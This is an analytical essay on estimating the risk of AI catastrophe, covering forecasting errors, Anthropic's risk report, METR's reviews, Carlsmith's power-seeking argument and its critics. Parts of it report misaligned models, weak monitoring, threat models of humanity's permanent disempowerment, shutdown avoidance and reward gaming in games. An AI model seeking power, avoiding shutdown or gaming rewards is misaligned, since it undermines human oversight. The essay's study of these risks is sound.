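Later forecasts of AI's abilities were also mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

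Todd's own forecasts also missed. In 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most people's forecasts were lower, but models reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem of that kind.

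He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, which fitted neither. He also thought in percentage points, although progress at a steady rate can take a score from 2% to 4% in the same time as from 10% to 20%. Forecasters can make both mistakes whether or not they calculate, since averaging two trends is itself a calculation.

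The record looks better over shorter periods. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed survey forecasts of several benchmark scores at the end of that year and judged them fairly good overall. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, people predicted 60% and models scored 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The tournament's participants, by contrast, had been forecasting up to three years ahead and had stopped updating in October 2022, the month before the release of ChatGPT.

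Superforecasters have since changed their minds about the pace of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and the public. In spring 2026, the panel estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. All three groups expected models to manage tasks of between three and four hours at that success rate at the end of 2026. According to Todd, models had already reached three hours in April.

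Forecasters did better on the wider effects of AI. Most of them, Todd included, expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. Economic output changes slowly, as millions of businesses adopt new tools, whereas a catastrophe might need only one system to fail. This difference weakens the skeptical argument that the same people may be right about AI catastrophe because it also depends on effects in the world. AI companies' revenue, another such effect, grew faster than most people forecast.

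### What the wording does to the number

When the institute surveyed the public alongside the tournament, the answers depended heavily on the form of the question. People who answered in percentages gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of very unlikely events, and their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. By Bayes' theorem, moving from the lower estimate to the higher one would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 800,000, but neither group had received any evidence.

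The survey changed the format and the examples together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Discussing the results, one reader thought the format alone was enough to explain the difference, because people associate percentages with ordinary events such as elections and "1 in a million" with lotteries. Another expected the examples to matter more. A third version of the survey, asking for "1 in X" with examples such as the roll of a die, would help separate the two effects.

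An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but the institute had not tested it, and an effect a thousand times weaker would still be too large to ignore. A change of format that altered a superforecaster's answer by a factor of eight would have as large an effect as the disagreement between superforecasters and experts about AI extinction.

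The tournament's background material on AI also showed participants seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. Anyone who started from those figures and adjusted a little would have ended up near the experts' median of 3%. Explicit updating does not avoid this problem, because the forecaster still has to choose a prior, which both the format and the examples could influence.

Question wording also affects AI specialists' estimates. The largest surveys of these specialists are the Expert Surveys on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times since 2016 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had the most respondents, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median answer was 5% when a question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly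 permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10% when another version asked for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome.

The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so the pattern matches the conjunction fallacy that Tversky and Kahneman found in professional forecasters. The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, though, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The averages were closer, at about 16% and 19%.

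Those averages are also much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. News reports can therefore summarize the same answers as a 5% risk, using the median, or a 16% risk, using the average.

The wording made an even larger difference to forecasts of when AI will arrive. The 2023 survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. Researchers who imagine whole jobs, such as surgeon or judge, may think of obstacles that don't occur to those asked about tasks.

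Even the combined date, which summarizes the answers of thousands of researchers, depends partly on analysts' choices that they never saw. Each researcher gave only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst must fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgment.

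The researchers who answer may also be unrepresentative. Only 17% of those invited to the 2022 survey took part, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to respond. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and concern about AI is common in that movement. A larger sample does not correct for this if the same sort of people volunteer.

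### The most recent answers

Recent surveys have not produced a single figure for the risk of AI catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the experts' median estimate was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so an overall estimate depends on how likely each pace is.

*Introducing LEAP*, which announced the expert panel, reports that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a probability of 23% and slow progress 28%, leaving 49% for moderate progress. The panel's acronym is unrelated to Chen and colleagues' forecasting method. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, and "slow" and "rapid" meant the same thing in both surveys, the overall risk is between 3.8% and 7.8%. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians from different surveys. One reader also argued that the announcement misreported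 the answers about the three scenarios. If the probability of rapid progress were 50% instead of 23%, with the rest split equally between the other two scenarios, the overall risk would be between 6% and 8%.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Support for a slowdown does not imply a particular probability of catastrophe. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% could favor a slowdown because the loss would be so large, while one who puts it at 10% could oppose it because they expect less careful developers to take the lead.

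### A verdict in words

Some organizations judge the risk without giving a number. Anthropic published its second report on the risks from its own models in August 2026, covering February to July. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". This category covers harm from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

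The argument for that rating resembles an explicit calculation, with words in place of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks it into eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment throughout its behavior without the company knowing. Four smaller claims support this. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and, separately, given its tests of the current ones. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with deliberately adversarial training and, separately, given how it trained the current models.

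The strength of the conclusion depends on how much the four claims overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each figure is the probability a person starting at 50% would reach from that body of evidence alone. If the four bodies of evidence are conditionally independent, the combined probability is about 0.6%. If they all contain the same information, it can be as high as 15%. Another claim is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from this kind of misalignment. If that means 60%, the remaining risk is between 0.2% and 6%. Some readers would call 6% low and others would not, and the wording is consistent with either view.

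METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

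Anthropic and METR therefore chose the same word, but METR's reasons are less reassuring about future models. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable successor trained the same way may be safe too. But a judgment based on a model's inability to do enough damage holds only until a model can. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic already had an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the other main model the assessment covered.

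METR had earlier agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while doubting its evidence. In March, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is informal updating on evidence, and a likelihood ratio would show how much those weeks should lower the odds of danger. If a dangerous model had an even chance of causing a visible incident in that time and a safe one had almost none, the lack of an incident would about halve the odds. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of the same model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this.

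In March, METR had relied on a record of few incidents, but by the autumn that record no longer held. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a wave of incidents involving misaligned models, after which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

Readers can check some parts of a verdict like this one. The change from "very low" to "low" and the list of claims are public, so anyone can look for a missing route to catastrophe. This check is sensible because people who judge a list of causes tend to neglect whatever is not on it. Anthropic's argument concentrates on eight pathways to harm from naturally arising misalignment, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* argues that the company gives unsatisfying reasons for thinking the remaining risks are low.

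The evidence is harder to check. METR based its October review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. METR saw much more for a November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but readers have to take both judgments largely on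 trust.

The word "low" also can't be scored against events. If no catastrophe follows, the verdict will seem correct whether the risk was 0.01% or 10%, and if one does follow, the company can say that unlikely things happen. Cotra complains more generally that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders could verify or falsify. A number for a single catastrophe would be almost as hard to test, but readers could work out what it implied. Suppose that Anthropic's "low" described the risk over each six-month period and stayed the same for five years. The total risk would be about 1% if "low" meant 0.1% per period, and about 18% if it meant 2%.

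## Estimates that multiply the steps to catastrophe

A stage estimate assigns a probability to each step, so anyone who doubts a step can change its probability and see how much the result changes, which they can't do with a risk rating of "low". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made a stage estimate of the risk that people lose control of AI systems that then permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

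### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering or political strategy. They make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith estimates the probability of each one given that all the earlier ones are true.

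1. Feasibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
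5. Disempowerment: the problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: this loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future (95%).

The product is

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Someone who counts any permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe can stop after disempowerment, at 5.4%.

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. He has doubts about incentives because collections of specialized programs might do most of the work without any of them planning in the relevant sense. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many alignment problems before deployment, unless systems actively deceive their testers. He gives disempowerment only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the defeat of everyone on Earth.

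Modest changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on their product. Adding ten percentage points to each, with the last capped at 100%, gives 13%, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.6%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

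In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, for reasons he later explored in his essay on predictable updating. He left the six probabilities in the report as they were, and they still multiply to 5%, so readers cannot tell which premise he changed his mind about.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Twelve people reviewed the report and gave their own probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (the AI safety researcher Nate Soares).

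Comparing estimates premise by premise helps to locate such disagreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave six numbers that multiply to 44%. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gave numbers that multiply to 0.4%, lower by a factor of about 108. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 5 (75% against 15%), disempowerment for 3.2 (95% against 30%), feasibility for 2.6 (77% against 30%) and high-impact failures for 1.8 (90% against 50%). The other two premises together account for the remaining factor of 1.5. The gap comes from several moderate disagreements in the same direction rather than a single enormous one.

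Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to assess the same premises. They first worked alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. The table compares their median answers with Carlsmith's.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
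| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were twice as confident as Carlsmith that people will have a reason to build APS systems and will find them hard to align. But they were far more confident that people would then prevent or contain the damage, and they gave the last three premises together a probability of 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. Part of that gap is ethical, because whether human disempowerment would be a catastrophe depends on how much one values a future run by AI systems, and forecasting skill is little help with that question.

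Carlsmith moved a little toward the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments did not persuade him, and he was unsure how much to trust their record on such long-range questions. But he accepted that if higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, then to be consistent, he should be less worried after seeing lower ones.

### The first two premises in December 2026

Carlsmith put the chance of feasibility by 2070 at 65%, and AI has moved a long way toward it in five years. Alexander reports that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026, and by Todd's count it could already handle three-hour software tasks in April. Outperforming the best humans at mathematics or software development brings power. It is harder to tell whether current systems have the strategic awareness Carlsmith had in mind, or could outperform the best human strategists. But 44 years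 remain, and 65% now looks much too low.

The incentives are also visible in the competition among AI companies to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. One critic who considers Carlsmith's 5% much too low still gives this premise only 90% to 95%, because some other design might be more useful by the time APS systems are feasible.

Setting both premises to 100% shows the most they can raise the product. The table does this for Carlsmith, the superforecasters and seven of the reviewers, leaving their other answers unchanged. David Wallace, a philosopher, gave no figure for the last premise, so his products cover only the steps up to and including disempowerment.

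| Forecaster | Feasibility | Incentives | Original product | Product with both at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 44% | 63% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 30% | 51% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 9% | 28% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 1.7% | 21% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
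| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith's estimate roughly doubles. Wallace's rises more than twelvefold, because his low estimate rested mainly on his belief that APS systems were a long way off. The superforecasters' estimate hardly changes, because they already expected such systems and were optimistic about what would happen afterwards. Recent progress in AI has therefore removed one reason for low estimates but hasn't settled the disagreement about the others.

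The probabilities of the later premises should change too. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty partly reflected his view that 50 years is a long time to make progress. If APS systems arrive much sooner, researchers will have less time to learn how to control them. With the first two premises certain, raising alignment difficulty to 60% would bring his product to 15%. But he also hoped for "warning shots", smaller failures that would prompt people to act before trillion-dollar failures occurred. The misalignment incidents of 2026, after which OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training, may be an example. If they justified lowering high-impact failures from 65% to 45%, with alignment difficulty still at 40%, the product would be 7%.

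### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics argue that Carlsmith's method would underestimate the risk whatever the state of AI. Yudkowsky named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, including the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire. According to *multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, which Silver reported as 2%.

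By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of the nomination, which he went on to win. Silver's estimates for the two remaining stages implied only 25%. According to the entry, a low estimate may have been reasonable in August, but Silver should have asked how Trump would do in the last two stages if he passed the first four.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, able to pass each stage with a probability of 90%, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a probability of 40% at each stage. His chance of passing the first stage would be

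0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5,

the same as Silver's figure. But his chance of passing all six would be

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 0.11,

or 11%, seven times as high as Silver's product. After four successes, the probability that he was a strong candidate would be 87%, and his chance of passing the last two stages would be 72%, close to the market's figure. Each success is evidence about the candidate, so the conditional probabilities rise from stage to stage. The comparison with the market is a little unfair to Silver, though, because traders in March also had months of news that nobody could have had in August.

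Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should condition on earlier stages don't do it enough. Imagining that Trump has won four stages changes a forecaster's view of him less than watching him win them would.

Another part of the fallacy is a reluctance to give high probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of being true, and someone splits it into 24 parts, all of which must hold. If they give each part 95%, which already sounds confident, they will reach an overall probability of 29%. To reach 90%, they would have to give each part 99.6%. Readers who know about overconfidence may be especially unwilling to go that high. Both a skeptic who adds stages and a pessimist who lists everything that must go right for humanity to survive can exploit that reluctance.

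Yudkowsky's remaining criticism is that people treat stages as necessary when there are other ways to reach the outcome. He does not think this was important in Silver's forecast, but it is relevant to AI. Carlsmith accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also leaves out disasters caused by people deliberately misusing AI.

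Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the format. His own estimate also changed with the format. It was 77% with three premises (85% × 95% × 95%) and 69% when he gave quick answers for all six.

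Soares also expects the stages to share a hidden common cause. If the first few stages that somebody named in advance come to pass, the reasoning behind the list was probably sound, so the later stages become much more likely. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related point about a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. He argues that someone with no idea whether each layer will hold should give disaster a higher probability than they might at first, because of how the layers are related.

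### Replies to the charge

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so an estimate that multiplies the stages of a listed route can be wrong only if its inputs are wrong. Jeff Kaufman makes this defense in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* of his calculation of the odds that cryonics would work, which was Yudkowsky's most scathing example. He says that he made every probability conditional on the earlier ones and found only one realistic route to success. He agrees that it is hard to fully imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened. He also admits that his first version had so many entries for "other" problems that they alone gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing. He later corrected this.

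Kaufman points out that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of successive stages, for example to estimate how many website visitors will buy something. He says these estimates work fairly well, and much better than guessing the final rate directly. But nobody can measure the probability of each step to AI catastrophe the way a business can measure how many visitors complete each stage, so the comparison supports the method of multiplying more than it supports the probabilities Carlsmith uses.

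Carlsmith discussed the problem in the report and tried several safeguards. He rewrote the argument with three premises, assigned them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated both versions in terms of avoiding catastrophe, in case people tend to give low probabilities to whatever claim they are assessing. These checks are fairly weak. He already knew his six-premise answer, and he doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias. In the restated versions, he replaced each probability with its complement, such as 35% for 65%, so the totals had to agree.

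Soares wanted a different test, one that treats survival as the outcome requiring many steps. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these would give only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith applied Yudkowsky's objection about alternative routes to this pessimistic estimate, replying that humanity might not need all three conditions, since a less competent research community could still solve an easy problem.

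Carlsmith thinks the number of stages should depend on the claim. Multiplying is correct when a prediction has several unlikely parts, such as that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. A forecast with only one or two premises can hide parts like these. If a common cause links the stages, he would make it a separate premise. He doubts that there is an obvious one here, because the difficulty of alignment does not seem to depend on when AI arrives or how well governments respond. But he was considering a higher probability for disempowerment, because a failure large enough to cause $1 trillion of damage might also be large enough to defeat everyone.

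People who estimated both the individual steps and the overall risk provide some evidence about the size of the effect. Kokotajlo's numbers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. Both direct estimates are higher than the products, as the critics would expect. However, the experiments on chains of likely events found that people overestimate a chain when they judge it as a whole, so the direct estimates may be too high rather than the products too low. The superforecasters' two figures may also differ because the product of several medians can differ from the median of everyone's products.

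### The case that 5% is too high

Thorstad's criticism comes from the opposite direction. In his review, he put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%. Replacing those two answers with Carlsmith's 40% for each would raise his product from 0.00002% to 0.7%, a 32,000-fold increase. His estimate is so low because of these two extreme answers, so a reluctance to give extreme probabilities can't explain it.

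Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, explains part of his skepticism. The usual argument for alignment difficulty and high-impact failures is that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with almost any goal will seek it. Thorstad separates this into three claims:

- power would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals
- a wide range of agents are likely to pursue power
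- they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Carlsmith's conclusion needs the last claim, which does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad argues that these theorems establish weaker claims, for example that an agent will avoid being shut down. He says that some of the theorems assume nothing about the system's designers, who will try to avoid dangerous goals. He also objects to models in which an AI system is clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand or care about reasons against doing so.

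These objections weaken one argument for Carlsmith's premises but do not show that the premises are false. Someone who finds the theorems unconvincing has to rely on other evidence, some of which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review in *Artificial Intelligence*. In a boat-racing video game, designers rewarded an AI system for scoring points, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Another system learned to collect shields for protection from monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Developers can therefore produce systems with goals they did not intend, even when they are trying to control those goals. Neither example involved seeking power over people, so they do not justify any particular number for alignment difficulty, but they make 0.1% hard to defend.

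Bales and colleagues also agree with part of Thorstad's case, namely that the goals that matter are the ones future AI systems will actually have, which depend on training and design. They suggest that both sides should pay more attention to which goals are likely, instead of reasoning about all possible goals.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a longer chain, of ten conditions, and reaches a much lower number for an earlier event, the arrival of very capable AI. It estimates the probability that, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and will be deployed at scale.

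| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| People build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
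| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection, writing that any framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The judges of the essay contest they had entered gave estimates ranging from 10% to 45%. Ten equally probable stages would each need a probability of 79% to produce the lowest of those estimates and 92% to produce the highest.

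They argue that they avoided the multiple-stage fallacy because their conditions allow for many kinds of AI, and because they estimated the probability of each condition given the others, which can lower a probability as well as raise it. In a world close to transformative AI, for example, they expect much faster construction of chip factories, but also a higher risk of war, since countries that are falling behind might attack.

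The deadline is still 17 years away, but AI's progress in mathematics and software already makes 60% for the algorithms seem too low. Learning speed is harder to judge, because the condition covers skills that people acquire over years of practice. Setting both conditions to 100% would raise the product to only 1.7%. None of the five possible disruptions has derailed AI so far, although the companies' decisions to slow some training resemble the delays Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind. Setting those five to 100% as well would raise the product to 4.4%. The low estimate therefore depends heavily on the three physical conditions: running costs, robots, and the supply of chips and power.

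Their 16% for running costs came from a comparison with the brain. They estimated that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second and gave an 80% chance that AI would need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. They also estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and expected it to improve at most about 100-fold. AI systems already solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics on existing chips, which is evidence that this kind of work doesn't need so much computing. But the condition covers nearly all work, and so far AI has not caused a large change in economic output or employment.

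If 50% were the right figure for running costs, the product would rise from 4.4% to 14%. The three physical conditions may also share a cause, because AI that is good at research could help design better chips and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would speed up hardware progress much, because physical limits constrain energy efficiency. Someone who disagrees with them should raise several of their probabilities at once.

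The risk of AI catastrophe by 2043 could be higher than their 0.4%, even if that estimate is correct. As they point out, an AI system that designed a weapon capable of killing everyone would need to do so only once, so it could be expensive to run and useless for most jobs.

### Distributions in place of single numbers

Carlsmith and his reviewers mostly gave one number for each premise, though they were very unsure of those numbers. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, used a range of answers instead. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, for probabilities based on Carlsmith's premises but without the 2070 deadline. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times.

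Multiplying single estimates from the survey gave a risk of 18.7%. The geometric mean of the simulated odds was equivalent to a risk of 1.6%. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Bates concluded that the risk from out-of-control AI is more likely than not below 3%.

An example with two premises shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the right probability for each premise is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The product is then equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. Its median is 9% and the geometric mean of its odds corresponds to about 13%, but its ordinary average is 25%, the same as 50% × 50%. Most of the possible products are below the average because one low probability makes the product small even when the other is high.

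Using distributions does not lower the average when the inputs are independent. Anyone betting on whether the catastrophe will happen should use the average, because about 250 of 1,000 such worlds would have one. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked what could justify taking a geometric mean over possible worlds. Another answered that the geometric mean of odds is a good default, with exceptions, for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people. Whether 1.6% is a sensible summary depends on whether the survey's answers represent different people's forecasts or different ways the world might be.

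Picking each answer separately also discards any correlation between one person's answers. People who think alignment is hard may also tend to think that failures would be hard to contain. If the answers to the two premises in the example were perfectly correlated, both would be 10% or both would be 90%, and the average product would be 41% instead of 25%.

The distribution is still useful for deciding what to investigate. When Bates compared the low-risk simulations with the high-risk ones, the most informative premise about uncontrolled AI was whether a misaligned system could gain enough power to overcome humanity. The self-described experts thought people would fail to stop such a system about three times in four, while the others gave roughly even odds. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differed most on this premise. Carlsmith gave it 40%, and the superforecasters gave it 5%.

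## Estimates that start from a prior and update on evidence

Forecasters who update on evidence instead of multiplying the probabilities of steps need a prior. For AI catastrophe, they have to base it on events that are only loosely similar.

### Choosing a prior

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the arrival of AI that surpasses humans. Five of them give a figure for extinction or serious failure. The table shows the range within each class and an average in which he gave some examples less weight.

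| Reference class | What the figure measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species driven to extinction | 0–67% | 6.69% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.29% |
| AI systems to date | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0–0.104% | 0.07% |
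| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

His prior for AI causing human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. Two forecasters who started at those extremes and saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would end up at 0.1% and 67%.

Much of that range comes from the choice of what to compare AI to. Someone who thinks of it as a new intelligent species starts with a prior more than a thousand times higher than someone who thinks of it as one more alleged extinction threat. The method of averaging also matters, since the geometric mean of the species figures is 0.52%, about a thirteenth of the average in the table.

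The figure for inventions shows how much a prior can depend on assumptions when the event has never happened. No invention has wiped out humanity, but Freitas-Groff avoided an estimate of zero by using a standard statistical rule that amounts to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1). If 81 past inventions count as threatening, the risk from the next one is 0.61%, and if only seven count, it is about 6%. Nobody has an objective list of threatening inventions. The record may also understate the past risk, because nobody would have survived to record an extinction.

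Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, and these figures, from 5% to 60%, were much higher than his extinction figures. Governments and corporations, which he treats as a kind of superhuman intelligence, control about 20% of resources on average across his measures. A share of resources is not a probability of catastrophe, and AI could use a large share to people's benefit. He expects the full existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, to lie between his extinction and control figures.

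He describes the work as rough, and some of the numbers are unreliable. For example, his geometric mean for AI systems to date (0.139%) is higher than the largest figure he lists for that class, which is impossible for a mean. The results are more useful for understanding what affects a prior than for supplying one.

A common objection is that this kind of forecasting turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other with its favorite comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which one a person needs to reach a high or low number. He would use the result as a starting point, then update on other arguments by asking what odds ratio each implies.

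### The objection that no number is good enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think none of these comparisons justifies a number. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government needs reasons it can explain to the people its decisions hurt. If it restricts the release of open AI models, for example, the companies that lose money can ask where the risk estimate came from. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such estimates in academic work or in a company's private decisions.

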